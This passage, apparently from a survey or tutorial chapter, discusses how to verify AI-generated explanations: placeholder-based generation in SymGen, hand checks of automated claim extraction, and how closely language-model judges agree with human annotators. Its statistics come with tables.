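A correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation gave the right reason. GPT-4 correctly predicted the moves of the agent that followed a fixed route 65% of the time when given sampled moves, but it never identified the reason for the move. The samples showed the agent going up and down the grid, which was enough for a good guess. When given the decision path instead, GPT-4 usually recognised the fixed route but predicted the next move correctly only 40% of the time.

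### Copying values instead of writing them

If people are unreliable checkers, a system can at least make their work easier. In SymGen, which Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) present in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, the language model writes placeholders instead of values. For the bank's letter, it might produce:

```text
Your yearly income of €{yearly_income} is below €{income_threshold}.
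```

A program then copies the values from the data into the text. When a reader points at a number, the display shows which field it came from.

The researchers tested the placeholders on summaries of basketball games written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of the authors checked whether each placeholder referred to the right field, and found that over 99.5% did. A simpler method, which matched values in the finished text to values in the data, linked only 35% to 46% correctly because many players have the same number of points or rebounds. Agreement among the three authors was 97.8%. Since most of the simpler method's links were wrong, an annotator couldn't have reached such high agreement by approving everything, so the 97.8% is more informative than the 94% in the invented example.

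The researchers then asked 60 people to decide whether summaries matched the game statistics. Each person judged four summaries, two with the links to the data and two without. The researchers had put an error in about half the summaries by replacing one placeholder with another whose value differed by no more than 2.

| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
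| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

The links made people about 20% faster and slightly more confident, but no better at finding errors. The lack of improvement is a little surprising because every planted error was a number from the wrong field, which the links could have exposed. A bank could use the saved time to check more letters, but it shouldn't expect the checks to catch a larger share of errors.

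Copying guarantees only that the value in the text matches the chosen field. *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses*, an MIT EECS article about the system, notes that the model can cite the wrong variable without the reader realising. The words around the values can also be wrong. If the model writes "below our €{income_threshold} minimum", the program will insert the correct figure into a false claim, since the bank has no minimum income.

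SymGen also lets the model write calculations, which allows more errors. In one of the paper's examples, the model added 1 to a value for no reason. In another, it copied several numbers correctly from the data but picked the wrong one as the highest. Copying values also doesn't fill in a reason that the model left out, and it repeats any typing error a clerk made in the data.

### Checking the automated checkers

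Reading every explanation by hand is rarely practical, so researchers often use a program or a language model and check a sample of its work by hand. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, for example, the value, sign and rank scores depend on claims that Grok 4.20 extracted from each narrative. The researchers chose a model from a company whose models had written none of the narratives, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. They also withheld the correct answers from Grok.

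They then checked 100 extractions by hand, five for each combination of narrative-writing model and dataset. Of these, 94 were fully correct. The six errors were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the top three features and one missed probability.

The true share of faulty extractions could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, which is small enough for comparing weak models with strong ones. GPT-4o mini got 29% of signs wrong, so a few extraction errors hardly affect its result, but they might matter for the best models. The check found one wrong sign among roughly 300, or 0.3%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's measured sign error rate was only 1.4%.

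The researchers also rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference between social groups. This protects against false findings, but an extraction error could still hide a real difference, as the researchers acknowledge.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, had an expert check two automated steps. Their system rewrites an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, translates the list into logic and uses a solver to test whether the conclusion follows. The expert found 207 of 209 translations correct. To compare their system with other methods, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide which of two reconstructions was more faithful to the original argument, and the expert agreed with 89.47% of its decisions.

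The appendix doesn't give the number of decisions checked. A result of 89.47% could come from 17 out of 19, which would make it very uncertain, or from a larger sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the reconstructions in the sample the expert checked, but the paper also relies on Claude's judgement to compare them with reconstructions by GPT-5.2 and other models. The check therefore can't show whether Claude favours its own work over theirs.

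### How good are language-model judges?

In *SimXAI* (2026), which studies conversations about a model's predictions, a language-model judge agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on whether a reply was faithful to the explanation tool's output. This task is close to comparing a letter with a decision path.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that model judges and human annotators agreed 80% to 95% of the time on whether sources supported a claim, depending on the judge and the annotator. Two people had agreed on 87.8% of an initial set of claims, so the judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

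One of the judges labelled equal numbers of claims in those samples as supported and unsupported. This balance makes raw agreement more meaningful, but it doesn't reflect how a judge would perform on text with few errors. If 2 in 100 claims were unsupported and a judge was wrong about 10% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones, it would flag about 12 claims as unsupported and be right about fewer than two of them.

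Judges can also be too lenient. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three judges and 12 people assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The two groups mostly agreed on the criteria about causes and remedies, but the judges passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity, while the people passed 58%.

A judge is more dependable for comparing systems than for approving a single text. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) found that two judges' scores correlated at 0.955 for whole systems but 0.666 for individual texts. Averaging over many texts cancels out most random error, but that doesn't help an applicant who receives one letter. Agreement between two judges also doesn't show that either is right.

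Kochelka and colleagues found that systematic errors don't cancel out in an average. To test whether models write less faithfully when the input contradicts what they learned in training, they had nine open models turn facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some of the facts were true, some were about invented names, and some were false because the researchers had swapped in the wrong name or date. The researchers rated 540 sentences by hand from 1 to 5 and used the ratings to refine the instructions for the judges, then tested the judges on another 108 sentences.

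| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 sentences | Weighted kappa, 108 new sentences | Same score as people, new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the new sentences, probably because the researchers had refined the instructions using DeepSeek. A judge's agreement with people must therefore be measured on examples that weren't used to prepare the judge.

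Using DeepSeek as the judge would also have led to a different conclusion. Its scores were 0.18 points lower for sentences based on false facts than for those based on true facts, while the gap in Kimi K3's scores was only 0.05. Kimi K3's scores were higher than the human ratings by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the gap in Kimi K3's scores, so even this small gap may come from the judge.

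The same bias could distort a comparison between explanations written with and without a structure. The judge's overall agreement with people wouldn't reveal this, so researchers need hand-labelled examples from each method to check whether the judge is equally strict with both. A judge that tends to pass explanations because they are true might also pass the bank's original letter, since the applicant's credit history really was short.
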